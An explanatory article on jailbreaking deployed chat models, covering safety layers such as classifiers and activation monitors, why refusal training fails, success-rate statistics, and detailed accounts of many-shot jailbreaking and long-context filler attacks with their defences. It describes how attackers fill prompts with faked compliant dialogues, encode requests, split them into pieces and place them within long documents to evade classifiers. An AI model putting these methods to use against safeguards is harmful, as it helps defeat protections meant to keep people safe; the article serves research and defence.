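# Jailbreaks of deployed chat models: long-context attacks, other families, and how providers respond to reports

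## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI chat model to give help its provider wants it to refuse. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse requests for things like a nerve agent recipe or working malware, and they add filters to catch what the training misses. Users have shared ways around these protections on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Some are role-play scripts in which the model plays a character without rules. Others put the request in code, spread it over a long conversation, or bury it under hundreds of pages of text.

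*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a usable test for a jailbreak. When a model refuses a request P, the attacker writes an altered prompt P′, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. Like an ordinary user, the attacker can only type into a chat window and can't see the model's internals, change the provider's instructions or rewrite earlier messages. The test doesn't measure the answer's quality, so confident, on-topic instructions count as a success even if they are wrong.

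Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two often appear together. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them when it reads that material on the user's behalf. The term's usage is not entirely settled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's strongest models, calls this the "indirect" kind and also has a "direct" kind, which overlaps with jailbreaking because a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

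A jailbreak is also quite different from an ordinary software flaw, which is usually a mistake in particular code. A programmer can correct the line and check that the exploit has stopped working. A jailbroken model has no such line to correct. It is following instructions and continuing text plausibly, which its training rewarded. Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained". OpenAI now similarly expects any model built on deep learning to have some universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work on many harmful requests with little change, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

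### The path of one message

When a user types a question into a chat app, the model receives much more text than the question. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or the app's developer about what the assistant is for, which tools it has, and what it should avoid. The earlier messages and replies come next, followed by the new question. The model reads all of this as one stream of text, and in a long chat most of it is the user's own writing or the model's responses to it.

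Several safety layers now stand between the question and a harmful answer. Their number and order vary from product to product.

A safety classifier may check the message first. This is a separate model or detector that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered such classifiers when they tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models with abstracts of research papers as background. Some abstracts, such as those on virus synthesis, triggered an empty response, so the researchers could not tell how the model itself would have behaved.

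If the message passes, the model reads it and begins to write. The next obstacle is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model on harmful requests so that it learns to decline them.

Another check runs while the model is generating its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system has detectors that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also checks every conversation, but only for whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber risk. Anything it flags goes to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response.

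Anthropic used to run separate classifiers on inputs and outputs, then merged them into one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains why with an example from testing, in which attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The output looks harmless without the prompt that set up the substitution. A classifier that saw both the prompt and the output cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers.

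Account monitoring comes last and works over a longer period. If an account repeatedly triggers the monitors, the provider may review it, apply stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. An attacker can therefore lose the account days after a jailbreak succeeds.

The classifier is separate from the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation, that model ships with safety classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities but only a limited release, ships without them. Classifiers can greatly reduce jailbreak success. Anthropic reports that its first generation cut it from 86% to 4.4%. *Bad Likert Judge*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied the strongest available filters to six models and reports that one jailbreak technique's success rate fell by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That cannot be right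 as stated, since no model's average success rate without filters was above 87.6%. The figure is probably a relative reduction of about 89%.

Averages like these may overstate how well a defence works, because they are weak evidence of how it performs against an adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, on its first-generation classifiers, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

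The claim "researchers jailbroke model X" is incomplete unless it says which defenses were in place. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak evaluations on the model without the production classifiers, so its results measure only that layer. Jailbreaking the full product is a different task and usually a harder one.

### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the system prompt, the conversation history, the new message and the reply.

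In late 2026, a context window of about a million tokens is standard. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of its current models, from the large Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox (2026). A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words, or six or more full-length novels, by Google's rule of thumb. A window above 32,000 tokens made headlines in 2023, according to AI Central's *The million token models*. The same article mentions a claimed window of ten million tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but adds that independent tests found its recall worsened past one million.

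The context window in a chat app can be smaller than the model's specification. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in chat and a million in the company's coding tool. When a conversation nears the limit, the app typically summarises earlier messages to make room, so late in a long chat the model may be working from a summary of the user's first messages.

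A large context window gives an attacker room for hundreds of faked dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests (many-shot jailbreaking), or for enough filler to weaken the effect of the instructions at the top (context exhaustion).

### Why refusal training fails

The usual taxonomy of jailbreaks is based on two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. They tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. When the requests were sent unaltered, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer 3% of the time and Claude never did. The researchers told both companies about their findings before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

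The first proposed cause is competing objectives. Training pushes a model to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One method asks the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation in the text the model learned from, so the model answers the request. This worked on seven of 32 requests to GPT-4 (22%), but on only two (6%) when a neutral greeting replaced the agreement. Another method, which bans the usual vocabulary of refusal, worked on 25% of requests, and on none when its rules were inverted. These controls are the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, although the sample is small.

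Mismatched generalisation, the other cause, occurs because refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower set of text than the one a model learns to read from. The model can therefore understand some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Requests in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. These models were vulnerable because they were capable enough to decode the requests, whereas the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not, and the requests succeeded only 3% of the time on it.

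Combining methods worked far better than using any simple one, and the strongest combination succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack, but other methods worked on it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix either problem. The conflict between objectives is built into the training, which penalises a model for drifting too far from the original, unfiltered model. Each new skill also adds inputs that refusal training has to cover. They argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it.

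Hung and colleagues found in 2026 that two older single-prompt jailbreak methods succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models. But an existing multi-turn attack, which is spread over several messages, still succeeded 59% of the time on GPT-5.2, and their own new attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model they tested. This is roughly what we would expect if providers had trained against known examples without fixing the underlying causes.

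It is less certain that these are the right causes. Wei and colleagues offered them as hypotheses and could confirm them only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis, and refines them by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. Many successful attacks draw on both causes, and a success does not show which one was responsible.

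### Counting successes

Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which it obtains a harmful answer by a stated standard. The rate depends heavily on that standard. *Into the Gray Zone* counts only answers that a judge model scores at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeatedly resending the same requests unchanged produced a 100% success rate under a looser check that only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when a judge model read the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

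Whether success is counted per attempt or per request matters just as much. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 18% with ten attempts and 64% with fifty. A provider could therefore truthfully report a 2% success rate per attempt while a critic reports 87% per request, allowing a hundred attempts, for the same attack on the same model.

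Some published figures now include the number of attempts. OpenAI reports an indirect prompt injection success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, these rates would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

But the simple formula overstates the danger because some requests are more vulnerable than others. If one request in ten gets through 20% of the time and the other nine never do, the average success rate per attempt is still 2%. After a hundred attempts at each, the attacker has an answer to only one of the ten, while the formula predicts answers to 87% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own unknown probability of success.

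In practice, success rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if all requests were equally vulnerable, because the easiest ones succeed first. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted success over N attempts with a power law, −log(ASR) = a·N^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law.

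The figure can also be calculated exactly from stored results. If k of M recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that N attempts drawn at random from the M include at least one success is 1 − C(M−k, N)/C(M, N), where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With one success in ten attempts and a draw of five, the chance is one half. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the attempts must differ from one another. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same reply to it, further attempts add no information to the first.

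The table sorts the main families of jailbreak by the layer each defeats. Anthropic's testers found that reconstruction and output obfuscation still worked against the company's first-generation classifiers. None of the families targets account monitoring, which attackers can evade by dividing the work among several sessions or accounts. OpenAI includes this tactic in its list of threats.

| Family | What the attacker does | Layer it defeats |
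|---|---|---|
| Role-play and refusal suppression | Sets the instruction to comply against the training to refuse | Refusal training |
| Encodings and obscure languages | Writes the request in a form that refusal training did not cover | Refusal training; classifiers that cannot read the form |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills a long prompt with faked dialogues of compliance | Refusal training |
| Context exhaustion | Fills the window until earlier instructions drop out or lose influence | System prompt; refusal training |
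| Multi-turn attacks | Approaches the request over several messages | Refusal training; classifiers that judge messages singly |
| Repeated sampling | Tries many variations until one gets through | Any layer that fails occasionally |
| Reconstruction | Splits the request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble | Input classifier |
| Output obfuscation | Has the model disguise its answer | Output classifier |

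## How do hundreds of faked examples override a refusal?

Many-shot jailbreaking depends on the number of faked dialogues in the prompt. A model that still refuses the real question after a handful of them will often answer it after hundreds. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

The attacker writes a prompt that looks like the transcript of a long chat. In it, a user repeatedly asks for things a model should refuse, and an assistant supplies them. Researchers call each question-and-answer pair a shot. The attacker adds their own question at the end and sends the whole transcript to the model as one message. Anil and colleagues generated their pairs with an internal model that follows instructions but has no refusal training.

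The basic version of the attack requires an API, the interface developers use to send text to a model from their own programs, because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't let users insert faked earlier turns.

The examples don't have to cover the attacker's topic. This makes the attack much more worrying, because an attacker doesn't need to already have answers like the one they want. Questions about deception still got harmful answers when the examples came from every other category, but not when they all came from discrimination. In most other categories, the mismatch weakened the attack without stopping it.

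### Learning from the prompt

The likely cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, a model that reads a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being told to. The faked dialogues are also examples of a task, which is to answer whatever the user asks.

Hundreds of faked examples fit only in a long context window. At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary that the company published after warning rival developers. The longest prompts in the tests on harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the prompts with 205 examples, each example took about 340 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen. The table shows the share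 of answers from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 that a refusal-detecting classifier judged harmful.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
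| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A dozen examples would have achieved almost nothing, and the rates were still rising at 205.

Two other tests used milder behaviour. In one, the examples showed an assistant insulting users who had asked harmless questions. Claude 2.0 copied this more than half the time after about eight examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The other used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and Anil and colleagues used it to compare models from different companies. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time after about 128 examples. So the evidence that the attack works across companies is strong, but it comes from one-word answers about personality, which are very different from weapons instructions.

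A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best other method that needed no access to the model's internals.

These models are now several generations old. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks of any kind, which it defines as methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

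### The power law

Success rates reveal little about short prompts. At eight examples nearly every answer is a refusal, although the model may already have moved some way towards complying. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, which is available even when the model would almost never write that answer. It followed a power law:

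−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and P is the probability of the harmful answer after the model has read them. The logarithm is natural, and E means an average over many questions. The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that the left side never goes below. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C sets the line's intercept (its height) and α sets its slope.

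As an invented example, suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a single yes-or-no question. After one example, the left side is 8, so P is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. After 16 examples, the left side falls to 8/4 = 2 and P rises to 14%. After 64 examples they are 1 and 37%, and after 256 they are 0.5 and 61%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the left side.

P is the probability of one exact answer, not the attack success rate, since a model can comply in many wordings. The left side ran into the hundreds for longer answers because it adds up the improbability of every token.

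The same kind of curve appeared when the team gave a model examples from six question-answering tests unrelated to harm. This is the main evidence that in-context learning drives the attack. The researchers also derived a power law from a simplified model in which one component averages information across all the examples. Neither result proves that the attack works by the same mechanism as in-context learning on harmless tasks, since different processes can produce similar curves. If it does, a provider can't easily remove the weakness without damaging an ability that customers rely on.

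Larger models were often more vulnerable. Among different sizes of Claude 2.0, the larger ones had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability. That fits the explanation, since larger models also tend to be better at in-context learning. However, on two of the harmless tests, an older family of models fitted a law in which size changed the floor but not the speed of learning.

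### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues looked at the two standard kinds of refusal training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. More training of either kind raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt had few examples, but neither kind reduced the slope.

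The team then trained directly against the attack, using many-shot prompts paired with harmless replies. Like the earlier training, this "merely delayed the jailbreak", according to Anthropic's summary.

The next table extends the invented example to show why. Each column after the second changes one number in the law.

| Examples | No defence | Higher intercept (C = 16) | Flatter slope (α = 0.25) | Higher floor (K = 3) |
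|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% | 3.9% |

Doubling C cuts P by a factor of about 3,000 when the prompt contains a single example, but the attacker can cancel this by using four times as many examples. A test with only one example would therefore overstate the defence. With a flatter slope, the attacker needs many more examples for each further gain. A higher floor caps P, at about 5% here, however many examples the attacker uses. The training the team tried had the effect shown in the third column.

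A delay can still be useful, because an attack fails if it needs more examples than the context window can hold. Anil and colleagues accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they worried that attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which lowers the intercept again. Context windows have also grown since then. The evidence for an unchanged slope is limited too. The targeted training used attacks of up to ten examples, and the tests after supervised fine-tuning used up to 30, so any claim about longer attacks assumes that the line stays straight.

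Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer another way to understand the delay. They treat the model as if it starts with a prior probability for each task it could be in and updates those probabilities with every example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of the "answer everything" task start at one in a million and double with each faked dialogue. After 20 dialogues the odds are about even. If training makes the starting odds a thousand times lower, reaching even odds takes only ten more dialogues.

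Arora and colleagues fitted their law to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one with safety training and one without. They found that the training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to learn from examples. Their law fits about as well as the power law, so the data are not enough to tell which is right. Under both laws, ordinary safety training makes a model less likely to behave harmfully at first but doesn't impair its ability to learn the behaviour from examples.

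Later attempts to train the weakness away have had mixed results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes fine-tuning on examples in which safe behaviour follows unsafe dialogue. According to Meta, this effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But when Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, ran the plain attack on Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate rose from 0.6% with no examples to 45% with 64, then fell to 42% with 128. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, the rate never went above 11%. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Meta's report discusses results for its 405-billion-parameter model and the later test allowed three attempts per request. Even so, "neutralised" seems too strong for the small Llama model.

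*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenges the 2024 finding most directly. Panickssery also worked on the original study. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the provider removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes.

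With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model insulted users in 96–97% of cases, depending on which of two AI judges scored the responses. After fine-tuning, it did so in 0–3%. On one set of harmful questions, harmful answers fell from about 45% to 2%. Sanitisation alone almost eliminated harmful answers on all three sets of questions, but it did not do the same for insults. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples, although the judges preferred the original's style in ordinary conversation.

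The slope also changed, which Anil and colleagues had not managed. It became roughly flat or even reversed on three of the four datasets. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to including attacks with invented markers in training. It may also have helped that they trained on attacks as long as the ones they tested, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on short attacks and tested longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because a small model struggles to understand unfamiliar markers.

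On the fourth dataset, the slope flattened but did not disappear. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful answers would return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. Ma and colleagues put the same model's window at 128,000 tokens, which would easily fit an attack of that length. The study shows that training can change the slope on a small model, but not whether the same holds for a large model with prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

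### Adding text to the prompt

A provider can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against attacks with 205 examples. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the user's text reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing a written warning both before and after the text reduced it to 2%.

The second result is impressive, but the team did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness, and reported no adaptive attack against it. The 61% covers only deception questions according to the main text, but questions from every category according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right, since the undefended rate for deception alone was 73%. Anthropic said at the time that it had put some mitigations in place and was still studying how changes to the prompt affected its models' usefulness.

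Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a smaller addition, SafeEnd, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. After the user's question, the provider adds one example of a harmful request and a short refusal. The provider uses the same example for every model and attack.

The idea came from studying two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers took one harmful question, placed more and more faked dialogues before it, and recorded the model's internal representation of the text at the final token. They plotted the results on a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of dialogues doubled from one up to 16, the question's position moved steadily from among the harmful prompts to among the harmless ones. The model seems to gradually stop treating the question as one to refuse.

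Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In their account, reading a harmful example shifts the model's internal state in roughly the direction that training on that example would, and a refusal shifts it back. The weights never change, so the effect ends with the conversation.

The mathematics is an approximation that holds only for small shifts. The formula for the drift is also an average over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more examples produce a bigger drift unless the size of each step also grows.

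The defence worked well in the paper's tests. On HarmBench, it reduced many-shot success from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The two commercial models started with much lower rates, which fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper labels these as attacks with 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives Qwen's undefended rate as 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. The starting figures for the two small models therefore look like their worst results rather than their results at 32. In a separate test with up to 256 examples, success stayed at or below about 4% on all four models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

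The safety example works much better at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This may explain why, in the 2024 results, refusals placed at the start barely helped, while a warning that also came at the end did help. The fine-tuning account doesn't easily explain this pattern, because position shouldn't matter so much if the safety example simply cancelled some of the drift. The example seems to work in large part because it is the last thing the model reads before it answers.

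SafeEnd's drawbacks appear small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by less than one point. Over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, barely changed on Llama but rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of two tests with Qwen.

The main uncertainty is how well SafeEnd would work against an attacker who knows about it, since the added example is fixed and public. Chen and colleagues leave more adaptive attackers to future work. They also relied on an AI classifier to decide which answers were harmful. SafeEnd counteracts harmful examples in particular, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that long prompts can weaken refusals even when their examples are safe.

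## Why do safeguards weaken as the context window fills?

The success of many-shot jailbreaking does not show how much of the effect comes from the examples and how much from the prompt's length. An attacker can also fill the context window without using examples. This is called context exhaustion, but the term has no settled definition. It covers three mechanisms, and a fix for one may not work against the others.

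The first reason is that the app may drop early text to make room, and any rule in that text can then no longer affect the reply. Suppose an app with an 8,000-token window keeps only the most recent text. A 500-token instruction at the top starts to disappear once the conversation after it passes 7,500 tokens. Developers can prevent this by resending the system prompt with every request and trimming only the conversation. Rules that the user or assistant set out earlier in the chat can still be lost or reduced to a line in a summary.

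In the second mechanism, the instructions are still in the window but have less influence. When a model produces a token, components called attention heads assign weights to all the earlier tokens, and each head's weights add up to one. Adding text therefore tends to leave less weight for the instructions. Suppose a system prompt has 100 tokens and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. With 1,000 tokens of other text, the system prompt gets two-thirds of the weight. With 10,000 it gets 17%, and with 100,000 it gets 2%. In real models, the instructions' share need not fall this fast, because some heads specialise in finding a relevant passage wherever it is.

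The third mechanism is a shift in behaviour over a long conversation. The assistant's own replies become part of the text it is continuing, so if it has already agreed to fifty requests, agreeing to the next one fits the pattern. This can happen even if every instruction is still in the context window.

Experiments with filler text mostly bear on the second mechanism, because the whole prompt still fits in the window.

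### Length without harmful examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of its content. The researchers filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens, then asked one of 50 harmful questions that models normally refuse. They tested six open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

They first varied the length of the faked dialogues while keeping their number at 128. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with short dialogues (about 8,000 tokens in total), 4% with medium-sized ones (32,000 tokens) and 92% with long ones (128,000 tokens), so the number of examples can't explain the difference.

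Next they replaced the harmful dialogues with harmless questions and answers, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones. On the two Llama 3.1 models, the essays and lorem ipsum often worked better still. The Qwen models generally resisted lorem ipsum and repeated examples better.

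But success didn't rise steadily with length. The next table shows attack success rates for medium-sized harmful dialogues that followed an opening instruction telling the model its restrictions were off.

| Model | No filler | 500 tokens | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 70% | 57% | 3% | 0% | 14% |
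| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 26% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 36% | 8% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 49% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 88% |

Most of the models were weakest at about 500 tokens, which is a short prompt. Two of them also failed badly at 128,000 tokens, the longest input they support. That looks more like a model breaking down at its limit than like safeguards gradually weakening. When the filler was essays, the first weak point moved to roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

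Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its filters off, is an even clearer exception. Adding two essays to the prompt raised the success rate from 16% to 49%, but adding all 116 reduced it to less than 1%.

The results also depended heavily on the opening instruction. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary request to be helpful, harmful dialogues succeeded no more than 10% of the time on any of the six models up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, the rate still rose to 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B. The scoring may also have counted some useless answers as successes, because the researchers told the judge model that the questions were almost always harmful and asked it to decide mainly whether the answer accepted or rejected them.

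A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to act as an assistant suggests that ordinary safety training has left a gap. Before the training, harmful dialogues jailbroke the model and harmless ones mostly didn't. Afterwards, it was more resistant to harmful dialogues but less resistant to harmless ones. We might expect this if the training covered many-shot attacks but not long prompts in general.

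### Where the request sits

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes NINJA, an attack that combines a harmful request with long, harmless passages on the same general topic. A small model writes the passages, which must not contain the answer. The attack uses no harmful examples or jailbreak instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious text can flag little except the request itself.

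The researchers used 80 requests from HarmBench. They recorded how often the model didn't refuse and, separately, how often its answer fulfilled the request.

| Model | Success without filler | Success with NINJA | Success with many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

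Mistral's results show why both refusals and task performance need to be measured. As the prompt grew, the model refused less often but also got worse at the task, so the attacker gained nothing. Longer prompts weaken a model's abilities as well as its safeguards, so they help an attacker only while the safeguards weaken faster.

In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best with the request at the start and much less well with it at the end. On Llama, refusals steadily rose and successes steadily fell as the request moved later. On Qwen, a request in the middle produced the fewest refusals but also the fewest harmful answers, apparently because the model often overlooked it. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o was also more likely to comply when its harmful goal came first.

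Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because refusal training usually shows a request followed immediately by a refusal. Thousands of words in between make the input unlike anything in that training, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results for SafeEnd, the defence that adds a refusal example to the prompt, which worked far better at the end than at the start. It also suggests that apps handling long documents can take the simple precaution of putting the user's request after the document.

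The type of filler also mattered. On Llama 3.1 8B, random web-page code had much less effect than passages on the request's topic. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which lorem ipsum succeeded on the same model. The reason may be that most of the earlier runs included a jailbreak instruction, which already pushed the model toward complying, so the filler needed to add only a little.

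A longer prompt takes more compute to process, so the researchers also asked how an attacker should divide a fixed token budget among attempts. With 10,000 tokens, about nine attempts with 1,000 tokens of filler each did better than a hundred attempts with none. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 tokens of filler each. These figures don't account for writing the filler, which the attacker can reuse.

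### Ordinary documents

Two benchmarks with nearly the same name test a more ordinary situation, in which someone gives a model a long document and makes an unsafe request about it.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 such cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. Workers found documents on topics such as fraud or self-harm and wrote instructions likely to draw out an unsafe answer. The researchers tested each instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe.

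Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.8%. None of the other 14 models reached 55%. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% with the instruction alone to 40.4% with the document, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. To be scored as safe, a model has to answer safely twice with a document but only once without one. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered safely 77.3% of the time on the bare instructions. If each of its two answers with a document were equally likely to be safe, and the two were independent, both would be safe in 60% of cases. Its actual score was 53.0%, so the documents themselves may have had only a small effect. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, far above its actual 13.4%, so most of that model's drop must come from the documents.

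The documents also give the model harmful material to work with, whatever their length. To separate this effect from that of length, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed. For those two models, the text's subject seems to have mattered more than its length. A second test supports this. Random words and unrelated documents reduced safety less than relevant documents did, especially on the GPT-4o models.

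The other benchmark is part of *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project by Huang and colleagues. It has ten multiple-choice tasks, and the researchers shortened any test longer than 32,000 tokens by removing text from the middle. Commercial models did better than open ones overall, but open models matched or beat them after extra training on long-context safety data. This suggests that the weakness is partly a gap in training. However, five of the ten tasks also appeared in that training data, so the scores probably overstate how well the improvement carries over to new situations.

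### Distance from the system prompt

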